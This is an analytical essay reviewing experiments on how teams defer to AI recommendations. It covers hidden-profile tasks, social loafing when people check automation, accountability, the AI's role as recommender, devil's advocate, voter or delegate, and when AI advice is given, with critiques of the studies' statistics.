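The two people could have identified Gamma without the chatbot if they had remembered and shared everything on their sheets, so rejecting the chatbot's facts can't be the only reason they failed.

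The teams discussed the chatbot's unique information more than the information unique to either person, although only one of the two differences was clearly significant. But only 5 of the 22 teams that obtained everything on the chatbot's sheet chose Gamma. Zercher and colleagues suggest that teams distrusted the facts because nobody could confirm them. In the videos, unfamiliar facts from the chatbot often surprised people more than unfamiliar facts from a teammate.

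Research on individuals suggests another reason why this is difficult. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people average their own prediction and an algorithm's with a constant weight, whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks. A constant weight would not work for these teams, because they needed to rely fully on the chatbot's facts while disregarding its conclusion.

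People may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models someone who has private information and receives an AI recommendation. The AI's value depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The paper also examines correlation neglect, which is treating overlapping evidence as independent. If the hiring panel's AI has only the chair's information and recommends D, its recommendation is based on three strengths that every member has already counted. A panel that treats the recommendation as independent evidence counts those strengths again.

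Teams could also have solved the problem by giving the chatbot the facts it lacked and asking again, since it could use attributes that people typed in, but few did. Teams with the partly informed chatbot asked for its facts more than twice as often as they gave it theirs.

Telling teams what the AI has and hasn't seen would probably help, because groups decide better when members know who knows what, as *Knowledge about the distribution of information and group decision making* (2009) also notes. Zercher's teams had to work out for themselves what information the chatbot had. A hiring tool could state that it has read the CVs but not the references, and list its evidence separately from its recommendation.

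### What the comparison leaves open

The two conditions with AI differed in several ways besides the amount of information the chatbot had. The three-person teams got correct advice, and at least one member could confirm each fact the chatbot gave. The two-person teams got wrong advice, and neither member could confirm the facts that only the chatbot had. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap of 39 percentage points in accuracy.

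Zercher and colleagues reduced the number of people so that every condition had the same three sheets of information in total. The partly informed chatbot in effect replaced the third person, so the comparison with teams without AI tests a chatbot against a colleague with the same facts. Accuracy was almost the same, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 24 points worse with the chatbot to 25 points better. The experiment is too small to show that the two are equally useful.

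The chatbot also used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that is far less capable than current ones. The chatbot opened with an offer of help and then waited for people to type. A current model might prompt members to share what they know, detect that its information is incomplete and recommend no one. It could also argue more persuasively for the wrong candidate, so better models would not necessarily reduce over-reliance.

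### Newer models that help groups share information

Experiments with newer models have mostly used AI to manage the discussion rather than to recommend an option. These experiments show whether AI can help groups pool their facts, but they don't directly measure deference.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 five-person groups to choose a city for a sporting event. Every member's facts favoured the same wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o, which had no facts about the cities, encouraged people to contribute and kept track of pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unassisted groups, but 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of unassisted groups, a difference that was not statistically significant.

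Sharing more information did not help because groups did not act on what they had heard. If groups with GPT-4o had added up the positive and negative facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Their choices were more closely related to information about the city they had all initially favoured than to information about the best one.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* reported a better result from a study of GPT-5 and 138 three-person groups, each choosing one of three job candidates. The model was again not given the candidates' attributes. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and questioned early agreement. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the model and 32.6% of groups without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

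Better software may explain part of the contrast with GPT-4o, but the task was also easier. Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so one person in every group had reason to prefer the best one. In Zercher's teams without AI, having such a member raised the success rate from 1 in 14 to 6 in 11. Participants also knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so a member could prove her case by counting them.

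Even when GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members revealed only 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate on average, compared with 1.7 without it. The model also made groups much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, whether or not it was the best one. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from persuading one remaining dissenter.

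Hsu (2026), in *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, gave groups of three people an AI agent that asked for information, integrated it, did both, or did not intervene. The agent that only asked for information brought out more unshared facts, but it increased members' mental load and made their decisions worse. Groups whose agent did not intervene decided most accurately. The three studies therefore don't show that AI assistance solves hidden profiles in general, and the form of the assistance seems to matter at least as much as the model.

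### Separating facts from advice

A follow-up to the pilot experiment could keep three people in every team and vary only the AI's information and recommendations. Each person would have one sheet, and some conditions would use a fourth sheet.

| The AI's information | Its recommendation | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the members have | Best candidate | Whether teams accept correct advice that contradicts their preferences |
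| A copy of one member's sheet | Wrong candidate | Whether teams resist wrong advice when they can confirm its facts |
| A fourth sheet that nobody else has | The same wrong candidate | Whether they resist it more when they cannot confirm its facts |
| The same fourth sheet | None | Whether they use the AI's facts better without a conclusion attached |

The copied and fourth sheets should make an equally strong case for the wrong candidate, so that comparing those two conditions would test Zercher and colleagues' confirmation-based explanation. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether a wrong recommendation prevents teams from using the facts that come with it. Within each condition, the researcher could tell half the teams exactly which facts the AI has, to see whether this helps them decide better when to follow it.

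## Assigning responsibility for deciding and checking

An accountant on a hiring panel may have the knowledge and the file she needs to catch the AI tool's error, but never open the file because she assumes the human-resources officer is checking. Whether anyone checks depends partly on how the organisation assigns deciding and checking, and on whether the members know who has which task.

### Four things that studies change together

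An instruction about responsibility can change who has the final say, who must check the AI, who must justify the result, and whether everyone knows who has these responsibilities. Only the last is role clarity. A panel can therefore have clear roles even if nobody checks the AI, as long as everyone knows that nobody does.

Replacing "decide together" with a note that names a decider and a checker makes roles clearer, but it also gives two people new duties. To vary clarity alone, a researcher has to keep the duties the same and change only what members know about them. The researcher can do this by assigning duties on private instruction sheets. In every group, the chair has to make the final decision and explain it to a manager, the human-resources officer has to check the AI's recommendation against both applicants' files, and the accountant has neither duty. All three members then read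 one more paragraph, which differs between the conditions.

| Condition | Paragraph that all three members read |
|---|---|
| Clear roles | "The chair makes the final decision and will explain it to a manager. The human-resources officer checks the AI's recommendation against the files. Everyone takes part in the discussion." |
| Unclear roles | "One member makes the final decision and will explain it to a manager. One member checks the AI's recommendation against the files. Everyone takes part in the discussion." |

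Both paragraphs are true, and the same people have the same duties in both conditions. But in the unclear condition, the chair does not know whom to ask about the files, and she may treat the checker's objection as a passing remark. The researcher should ask members in both conditions not to discuss who has which duty. Before the discussion, the researcher could also ask members privately, "Who is checking the AI?" to see whether the paragraphs had the intended effect.

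Testing whether naming one checker is better than making all members responsible for checking requires a different comparison. Some groups would read that the human-resources officer checks the AI, and others would read that all three members check it. Roles would be equally clear in both conditions.

### Why shared checking can fail

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel less responsible for a duty when others share it. Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task when working alone.

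Suppose the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and an accountant and a human-resources officer are both responsible for checking it. The accountant believes that her colleague catches 80% of the errors, so her own check can make a difference in only 1% of cases (0.05 × 0.2). The check takes ten minutes, nobody will know whether she did it, and she has other work that nobody else will do, so she skips most of the files. If her colleague reasons the same way and catches only 20% of the errors, wrong recommendations get past the colleague in 4% of cases, four times as many as the accountant expected.

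*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews research that found people loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution, when a co-worker performs well and when their work duplicates someone else's. All three conditions are likely when two people check an accurate AI.

The capable co-worker could also be an AI. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, uses "algorithmic loafing" to mean following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to analyse them. This looks much like automation bias, but if loafing is the cause, people should check more when others can see whether they do.

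### Two people monitoring one system

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured loafing among 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies and exchanged coolant while an automated system diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and proposed actions. They could check each diagnosis by opening two readings.

Some participants had sole responsibility for this monitoring. Others learned that they shared it with the person at the next workstation, that only the pair's joint result would count, and that a failure spotted by either partner would count for both. A partition separated the partners, and they could not talk.

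| | Person working alone | One member of a pair | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | 112.3 (78%) | 84.6 (59%) | 125.0 (87%) |

Members of pairs checked significantly less than people working alone, and the gap widened over the 48-minute session. If two people had each checked 78% of the diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 95% between them (1 − 0.22²). By sharing the duty, the pairs therefore lost roughly half of the improvement a second person could have brought.

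The difference between pairs and individuals was not significant (p = 0.18), which Cymek and colleagues take as a challenge to the idea that two people notice more than one. But their statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 6 fewer checks by pairs to 31 more, so a useful gain is quite possible. The correct interval is probably wider, because the analysis appears to count each pair's score twice, once for each member.

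The automation never failed in that experiment, so the experiment could not show whether loafing leads people to miss failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this in two experiments. People who worked in pairs and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined performance was no better than one person's.

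Loafing on this scale does not fully explain why the second person added nothing. Suppose a person working alone finds 80% of failures, and each member of a pair loafs and finds only 60%. If the two miss failures independently, together they find 84%. With the same proportional drop from loafing, a pair does worse than one person only if people working alone find more than about 89%. So either people working alone did find more than that, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect the gain.

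Other pairs expected feedback on their individual performance. Their members checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs then had an advantage. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had reported a similar result in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), where people loafed less after hearing that the researchers would track each person's monitoring.

These experiments varied who had to check and whether anyone would know who had checked. They did not vary role clarity, because all participants knew whether they shared the monitoring task.

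### Inspecting after a robot

People may also check less carefully when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. The others believed a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and they saw its marks. They were told to double-check the robot's results and find anything it had missed. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but the robot missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

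People working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, compared with 4.23 for people working alone. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Both groups searched about the same area of the boards for about the same time, and they rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw.

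Loafing is only one possible reason. People working alone had to find every defect themselves, and about a quarter of the images contained one. Those working after the robot had come across no unmarked defects in 240 images, and people tend to overlook things they rarely find. The two groups also signed up for separately advertised studies, so they were not randomly assigned.

A better test would give everyone the same marks but tell only half the participants that they would receive individual feedback on the defects they missed. If loafing is the problem, that half should find more defects than the others. The original experiment still shows that people can miss errors even when they clearly have a duty to look for them.

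### Telling people that they are responsible

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of instruction on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who each worked alone. Participants chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement. It also underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

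Everyone received basic instructions on using the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems can make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that EU data-protection law restricts purely automated decisions and that they were responsible for the selection. They also read that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment and would later answer questions about their reasoning.

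| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Interview transcripts opened, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning significantly increased some kinds of checking, but the responsibility instruction did not. People who read the responsibility instruction did, however, agree more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. Neither the warning nor the instruction significantly improved people's choices, perhaps because the task was easy enough that most people chose well anyway.

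The result does not rule out an effect of responsibility. The 95% confidence interval for the first job runs from about 4 fewer detailed pages to 8 more, which includes an effect as large as the warning's. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them, so those given basic instructions may already have felt responsible.

The responsibility instruction combined the final say, the duty to check and the duty to justify the decision, so if it had worked, the experiment could not have shown which of the three made the difference. The warning also told people to check, so its effect may not have come only from awareness of errors. An experiment on a real panel would need to test these parts separately. It would also need to count how often the panel chose the overrated applicants, because opening more pages is useful only if it helps the panel avoid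 choosing them.

### What people have to justify

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes responsibility, which is having a duty, from accountability, which is having to explain how one carried it out.

In a separate experiment, also published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a flight simulation to test the effect of accountability. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, automation bias fell when people were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins reports that accountability reduced both kinds of error that Skitka counted in the other flight simulations, omission errors (missing events) and commission errors (following wrong instructions).

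How much a group defers to AI probably depends on what its members have to account for. A hiring panel has a reason to read the files if it must explain why it chose an applicant, but if it must explain why hiring took three weeks, it has a reason to accept the tool's recommendation and finish early.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that, unlike with the students, assigning accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots' performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also link a sense of accountability to less automation bias. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so these findings do not show that an employer could reduce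 errors by making people feel accountable. Assigning accountability may also have had little effect because the pilots already felt accountable.

Accountability may not require a supervisor to be present. Wilkins told 20 people that they would be interviewed after playing a simulation with an automated partner, and told another 20 that nobody was collecting data. No authority figure was present, but the two groups differed in how much they shared resources and in their scores. However, people who think nobody is collecting data may take the simulation less seriously, so the prospect of an interview is not the only possible cause.

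Wilkins also cites a review that found accountability is most useful when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience. A hiring panel often knows its audience well. If the panel reports to the manager who bought the AI tool, having to justify its decisions could make it defer more to the tool.

If only the chair of a group must justify its decision, the other members can still leave the checking to one another. The monitoring experiments suggest addressing this by having each checker record which files she opened and what she found, and by giving her feedback on the errors she missed.

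### Rank and blame

Presenting an AI as a junior assistant to encourage people to examine its advice more closely can have the opposite effect, as Gall and Stanton (2024) found in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*. They gave 31 people the rank of two stars in a simplified air-traffic game and paired them with AI teammates that had one, two or three stars and looked either human or machine-like. All the AI teammates had the same error rates.

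Participants accepted more recommendations from low-ranked and human-like AI teammates, and took more of the blame when the team failed. Gall and Stanton had expected people to accept more from a human-like superior than from a human-like subordinate. They did not count acceptances of correct and wrong recommendations separately, so accepting more may have helped or harmed the team. Each participant also worked alone with the AI, so the effect of rank among human colleagues, such as a junior accountant and a head of finance, could be quite different.

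How people assign blame might also affect deference. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in a vein. The technician worked without AI, asked an AI for help, or had an AI that monitored the scan automatically. In half the conditions, the technician made an error and then corrected it. The researchers combined the results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising.

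The expert's errors lowered people's ratings of the expert on all eight measures that the two studies shared, even though the work ended successfully. Trust in the AI changed comparatively little, and trust in the human-AI team did not change significantly. Because the AI made no errors, this does not show that people forgive an AI more readily than a person. A fair comparison would include a condition in which the AI makes the error and the expert corrects it.

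The results nevertheless suggest the hypothesis that experts may defer to avoid blame. Suppose an accountant expects twice as much blame for wrongly overruling the AI as for following its wrong advice. If p is the probability that the AI is wrong, her expected blame is 2(1 − p) for overruling it and p for following it. Overruling therefore reduces her expected blame only if p is greater than 2/3. If she is 60% sure that the AI is wrong, objecting would help the panel but increase her expected blame.

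Kim and colleagues did not test whether fear of blame makes teams defer to AI, since their participants were observers, not team members making decisions. A group experiment could test this by telling half of the groups that a later review will treat wrongly following the AI and wrongly overruling it as equally serious. If fear of blame causes deference, members of those groups should overrule the AI more often when they privately think it is wrong.

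In the medical study, people also rated technicians as more expert when the AI monitored them automatically than when they asked it for help. If professionals expect to be judged this way, some may avoid asking for a check. Making the check routine would remove that worry.

### Whether to add a second checker

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts role design into law. Providers must supply high-risk systems, including those for selecting job applicants, in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of automation bias. The experiments give this requirement some support. Kupfer's warning increased checking without improving decisions, but in the experiment with flight crews, people who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions.

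The second person whom Article 14 requires for certain biometric matches may add more than the monitoring experiments suggest, because Cymek obtained a much better result with inspectors who worked one after the other. Participants searched simulated X-ray images for a rare target, the letter E, without any AI. In one experiment, the second inspector did not see the first one's marks. In the other, the second inspector saw scripted marks presented as the first inspector's, which stopped appearing in the last quarter of the images.

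| Targets found | One person alone | Two people combined |
|---|---|---|
| Second inspector saw no marks | 40% | 71% |
| Second inspector saw marks until the last quarter (results for that quarter) | 36% | 67% |

In the first experiment, two people working independently would have found about 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. Pairs also raised more false alarms than one person, but these were rare (3.0 versus 1.6 per 320 images). The second experiment is weaker evidence about real pairs who share their marks, because Cymek combined the results of people who had never seen each other's work.

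The contrast with the chemical plant arises partly because the inspectors had more to gain from a second person. If two people each independently detect a share d of the errors, the second adds d(1 − d) to the share detected. This is 24 percentage points when d is 40%, but about 5 when d is 95%. The inspectors also had no other task to turn to, whereas people in the control room could spend the time they saved on other work.

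Seeing a colleague's answer may encourage loafing when people are busy. Cymek describes earlier experiments in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. People who checked second did much less checking if they saw the results of a highly reliable first checker, but showed no loafing if they did not see those results. In both cases, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

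The evidence therefore supports adding a second checker who works without seeing the first one's answer and receives individual feedback, especially if one person misses many errors. It gives much less reason to expect a benefit from telling two busy people that they share the job. Article 14 requires separate confirmation but does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer.

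Two people who never see each other's answers may still make the same mistake, because both see the AI's answer. Suppose each of them rejects 60% of false matches. If their judgments are independent, 84% of false matches will be rejected by at least one of them. If both catch only the obvious errors, they will reject the same 60%, and the second person won't catch any that the first missed.

A second checker can also increase under-reliance. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of true matches and either can block a match, together they could block up to 20% of true matches. Before adopting such a rule, an organisation can estimate both effects by giving two people the same set of known true and false matches and comparing their joint decisions with each person's individual decisions.

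## Setting the AI's role and when it speaks

An organisation that gives people duties also has to decide what the AI does. A hiring tool can recommend an applicant, set out the evidence, argue against the panel's choice or cast a vote. Its role affects what the panel could defer to, and its timing affects whether members have formed their own views before it gives its input.

### Six roles for an AI

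| Role | What the panel sees | What deference would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | The name of an applicant, perhaps with reasons | Choosing that applicant because the tool did |
| Analyst | Evidence for and against each applicant, with no verdict | Accepting the tool's selection of evidence without opening the files |
| Devil's advocate | Objections to a recommendation or to the panel's own preference | Dropping a choice because the tool objected, without checking the objection |
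| Voting member | The tool's ranking, its answers to questions and its vote | Changing a vote to match the tool's |
| Coach | Comments on a choice the panel has drafted | Revising the draft as suggested without judging the comments |
| Delegate | A decision the tool has already made | Letting the decision stand without reviewing it |

Reliance is easiest to measure when the AI is a recommender, because everyone can see its answer. An AI analyst gives no verdict, so a researcher can only compare the panel's choice with the answer the model would have given. A match doesn't prove reliance, because the evidence itself may have persuaded the panel. An AI that only manages the discussion, like the one in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, doesn't judge the candidates, so it gives the panel no opinion to defer to.

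### Recommender, analyst or devil's advocate

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI: recommender, analyst and devil's advocate. The 140 participants worked alone, sorting 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. For each item, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's contribution and gave a final answer. People in a pilot study were right about 80% of the time. The AI was right on 90% of the items for some participants and 65% for others, and the researchers told participants how accurate their AI was.

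The recommender named a category and highlighted words for and against it. The analyst highlighted words for and against every category and marked the two most likely. The devil's advocate highlighted words against the participant's answer and suggested an alternative, even when the underlying model agreed with the participant.

At both levels of accuracy, participants agreed with the AI most, and switched to its answer most often, when it was a recommender. The table lists the main significant differences in the other results.

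| | AI right on 90% | AI right on 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender better than both other roles | Analyst better than devil's advocate |
| Over-reliance | Devil's advocate lower than analyst | Analyst and devil's advocate lower than recommender |
| Under-reliance | Recommender lower than both other roles | Highest with the devil's advocate |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. The evidence for the reduction is weaker with the more accurate AI, which was wrong on only two of the 20 items. For that AI, over-reliance was significantly lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyst, but not significantly lower than with the recommender.

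Their formula also differs from the one used here because it counts every wrong final answer on items the AI got wrong, even when the participant chose a third category that the AI had not predicted. Participants with the analyst or the devil's advocate never saw the AI's prediction itself, so a lower figure for these roles means fewer errors but not necessarily less deference.

The rise in under-reliance is easier to explain. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI objects to every answer, four out of five objections are to correct answers. Because the AI always objects, an objection doesn't indicate that an answer is wrong and can help only by making people look at the evidence again. Participants were also reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, however accurate the AI was.

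Ma and colleagues suggest changing the AI's role from case to case. The AI would give a recommendation when its confidence is high and only an analysis when its confidence is low. This would work only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy.

### A devil's advocate in a group

An AI devil's advocate can challenge either an AI model's recommendation or the group's members. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Members answered privately, saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat and answered again. The majority's final answer counted as the group's decision.

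The researchers deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences out of RiskComp's training data, so that these cases would be unfamiliar to it. RiskComp was right on 37.5% of the unfamiliar cases and 62.5% of the familiar ones. Each group judged two unfamiliar cases and six familiar ones. The practice cases were all familiar, and RiskComp was right on 75% of them, so participants had little warning of the problem.

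A separate language model, GPT-3.5, played the devil's advocate. In some groups it posted three short questions at the start of the discussion, and in others it replied whenever a member argued for the position it was challenging. The table compares each version with groups that had no devil's advocate.

| Whom it challenged | Questions at the start only | Replies throughout |
|---|---|---|
| RiskComp's prediction | Groups followed somewhat more correct predictions (p = 0.06) | Groups were more accurate (p = 0.047) |
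| The group's initial majority | No significant effect | No significant effect |

None of the four versions significantly changed over-reliance. The version that challenged RiskComp throughout raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations, which is about half a case per group, or about 7 percentage points for a case that half the groups get right.

This is weak evidence of a benefit. The researchers compared four versions with the control groups on three main outcomes, and only one of the 12 comparisons was significant. If the devil's advocate had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). The outcomes are related, so the true figure is probably lower, but the result needs replicating.

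The gain also came mainly from cases that resembled RiskComp's training data, rather than from unfamiliar ones. The devil's advocate was given RiskComp's predictions but no information about the gaps in that data. Chiang and colleagues suggest that with this information, it might have helped groups recognise the unfamiliar cases. Similarly, a hiring panel's devil's advocate could point out that the screening tool was trained on few applicants with foreign qualifications, which is more useful than a general warning that the tool might be wrong.

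A devil's advocate that challenges the majority can increase deference to the AI. On a yes-or-no question, when the majority disagrees with the AI, arguing against the majority means arguing for the AI's answer. When the majority agrees with the AI, this devil's advocate takes the same side as one that challenges the AI.

| Initial majority | A challenger of the AI argues for | A challenger of the majority argues for |
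|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the AI | The other answer | The other answer |
| Disagrees with the AI | The majority's answer | The AI's answer |

A group that has correctly rejected the AI's recommendation may face arguments for it from a second AI. An organisation mainly concerned about over-reliance should direct the second AI's objections at the recommendation.

Chiang and colleagues offer other explanations for the lack of effect. The model may have argued unconvincingly, or its challenges may have made members less confident and less willing to talk. Objections from people also tend to work less well when they are staged than when the disagreement is real. If a language model takes the role, members don't have to worry that the group won't accept them, but the objections still aren't sincere.

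Groups whose devil's advocate challenged RiskComp throughout wrote about 200 more words each than the control groups. They had the highest accuracy but rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than the control groups did. An organisation that chose a design by surveying its staff could reject the most accurate one. Some complaints were justified because the model repeated itself and asked about facts missing from the case files. A current model would probably do this less.

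A devil's advocate could also speak only when it has a reason to. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, after each new message, GPT-5 rated how helpful an objection, a summary or a prompt to a quiet member would be on a scale from 0 to 100, and it intervened only if the highest score was above 70. Objections scored higher when members agreed quickly without considering alternatives. The groups made better decisions, but most participants saw both objections and summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how much the objections contributed.

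### Giving the AI a vote

In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave an AI the same formal power as the people in its group. Twenty English teachers worked in pairs, and each pair formed a committee with the AI to rank three student essays. All three members reviewed the essays separately, presented their rankings, questioned one another and voted. A trained model produced the AI's scores, but a researcher secretly controlled when it spoke and which prepared replies it gave.

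The teachers valued the AI's opinion and thought it could make the result more objective. But it played a secondary role because it could not follow the discussion closely or build on what others said. It could change its ranking only if it was unsure of its scores and both teachers agreed to the change. Zheng and colleagues did not include committees in which the AI gave advice but had no vote, so the study cannot show whether a vote makes people adopt more of an AI's judgments.

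An AI's vote can change a group's decision without changing anyone's mind. If two teachers disagree about which essay should come first, the AI decides the matter by siding with one of them. On a three-person hiring panel choosing between two applicants, the AI's vote can turn a 2–1 majority into a tie, so the panel needs a rule for ties.

A researcher can separate the AI's voting power from its persuasion by counting the votes with and without the AI's. If the result differs, the AI's vote decided the outcome. Any persuasion will appear as a difference between members' initial judgments and their votes.

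### Advisers, coaches and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 participants play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The same language model served as an adviser that suggested offers in one game, a coach that commented on offers the player had drafted in another, and a delegate that acted for the player in the third. On each turn, players could choose whether to use the AI.

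Participants preferred the adviser (44%) to the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The AI's proposals created more value than the players' own in all three games, but players with the adviser or coach often changed, overrode or ignored them. According to Zhu and colleagues, the delegate did better because players didn't filter its proposals, not because the proposals were better.

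When the AI is better than the team's members, the filter is a form of under-reliance. With a less reliable AI, it would catch errors that would go through if the AI acted as a delegate. Players bargained for themselves instead of reaching a joint decision, so the experiment is better evidence of how control affects individual use of AI than of how it affects group deference.

### Anchoring and entrenchment

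A group that gets the AI's recommendation at the start may judge everything else in relation to it, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring). But a group that gets the recommendation late may dismiss it even when it is right, as some of the puzzle teams that talked first did, because people tend to defend an answer they have already committed to (entrenchment).

If timing only makes a group more or less willing to follow the AI, the best choice depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a group follows 90% of correct recommendations and 70% of wrong ones when it sees them early, and 75% and 40% when it sees them late. For yes-or-no questions, the accuracy formula used earlier, with p as the AI's accuracy, gives:

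**Early: 0.90p + 0.30(1 − p)**

**Late: 0.75p + 0.60(1 − p)**

Early and late advice give equal accuracy when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, early advice gives 78% accuracy and late advice 72%. If it is right 60% of the time, early advice gives 66% and late advice 69%.

In two laboratory experiments reported in *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, an INSEAD working paper, teams making predictions adopted an algorithm's advice more readily when it came earlier, and they performed better as a result. But they also put less effort into working out together how the predictors related to the outcome. In the second experiment, which also varied the algorithm's quality, early advice from a poor algorithm made teams perform worse. A team that will face many similar cases may also lose the chance to build its own expertise.

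Experiments with individuals suggest that giving advice later can improve how people use it as well as reduce their reliance on it. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Some received the AI's advice together with the clinical information, some received it after making an initial diagnosis, and others received none. Those who received it after an initial diagnosis performed best. They examined the clinical information and the AI's reasoning more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis, the opposite of what would happen if they had become entrenched in it.

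People who know less about a task may gain less from forming their own view first. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* asked people to watch game-show contestants talk and predict whether they would cooperate. Participants had limited success, and an algorithm did significantly better. Participants relied more on the algorithm's predictions when they saw them before the video than when they saw them after it. Because the algorithm was more accurate, relying on it less probably made their own predictions less accurate. A team should therefore be more willing to delay the AI's advice when its members know enough to make a useful initial judgment.

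### Facts and ideas can come earlier

When an AI supplies facts rather than a recommendation, the group has less to anchor on, so there is less reason to delay it. In *It depends on the timing*, Yan and Gurkan (2023) studied 47 four-person teams that ranked five energy drinks by expected profit. Each member had 14 of the 25 facts. While the teams talked by video for 15 minutes, a scripted chatbot posted three important facts, two minutes apart, but no recommendation. It started either at the beginning of the discussion or halfway through.

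Teams that had the chatbot first averaged 8.24 out of 12, compared with 6.54 for the others. The published F statistic (38.06) and p-value (0.01) are inconsistent. The means and standard deviations imply an F of about 5 and a p-value of about 0.03, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Yan and Gurkan attribute the difference to a ripple effect, in which members see the chatbot share information and start to do the same. They used software that scores how analytical people's language is, rather than counting the facts that members shared. In the first half of the discussion, teams with the chatbot scored 30.3 and teams still waiting for it scored 22.6. In the second half, the scores did not differ significantly. Members who had the chatbot early also rated their teammates' information more highly, but the question asked them to compare it with the chatbot's.

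In a related paper, *Early Chatbot Assistance Can Enhance Team Decision-Making by Promoting Cognitive Diversity*, Gurkan and Yan (2023) report that early assistance increased the exchange and integration of information. But teams with the early chatbot may have performed better partly because they had more time to use the facts. They had all three with about 11 minutes left, while the other teams had only about three and a half minutes to use the last one. A condition in which a person shared the same facts at the same times would show whether the chatbot itself made a difference. The experiment also had no condition without a chatbot, so it can't show whether late facts were better than none.

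The AI should also offer its ideas early when a team has to choose among ideas. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), Huang, Yu and colleagues gave 148 three-person teams a product-design task, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to review. Some teams could use a language model only during the search, and others only during the selection. Experts rated proposals from teams with early access 0.36 points (0.62 standard deviations) higher than those from teams with late access, although both groups used the model about equally often. Late access brought no detectable improvement over having no AI.

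Early access to the model increased the number of ideas a team had before selection from about 4 to about 20, and the teams then cut these to fewer than three proposals. Teams that got access late began selecting with about 4 ideas, then used the model to look for more, and submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI. The model's output was also more likely to end up in the submission almost word for word, without appearing in the team's chat, when access came late.

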